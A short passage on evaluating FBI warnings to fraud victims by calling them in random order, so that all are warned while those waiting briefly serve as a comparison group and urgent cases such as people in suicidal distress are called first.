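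Researchers can often test warnings without withholding help from known victims, which would be unethical. When the FBI has more victims to notify than agents can call in a week, the agents could call them in random order. Everyone would still receive a warning, and the people waiting would briefly serve as a comparison group. Agents would need to call anyone who showed signs of suicidal distress or was expecting a courier first.
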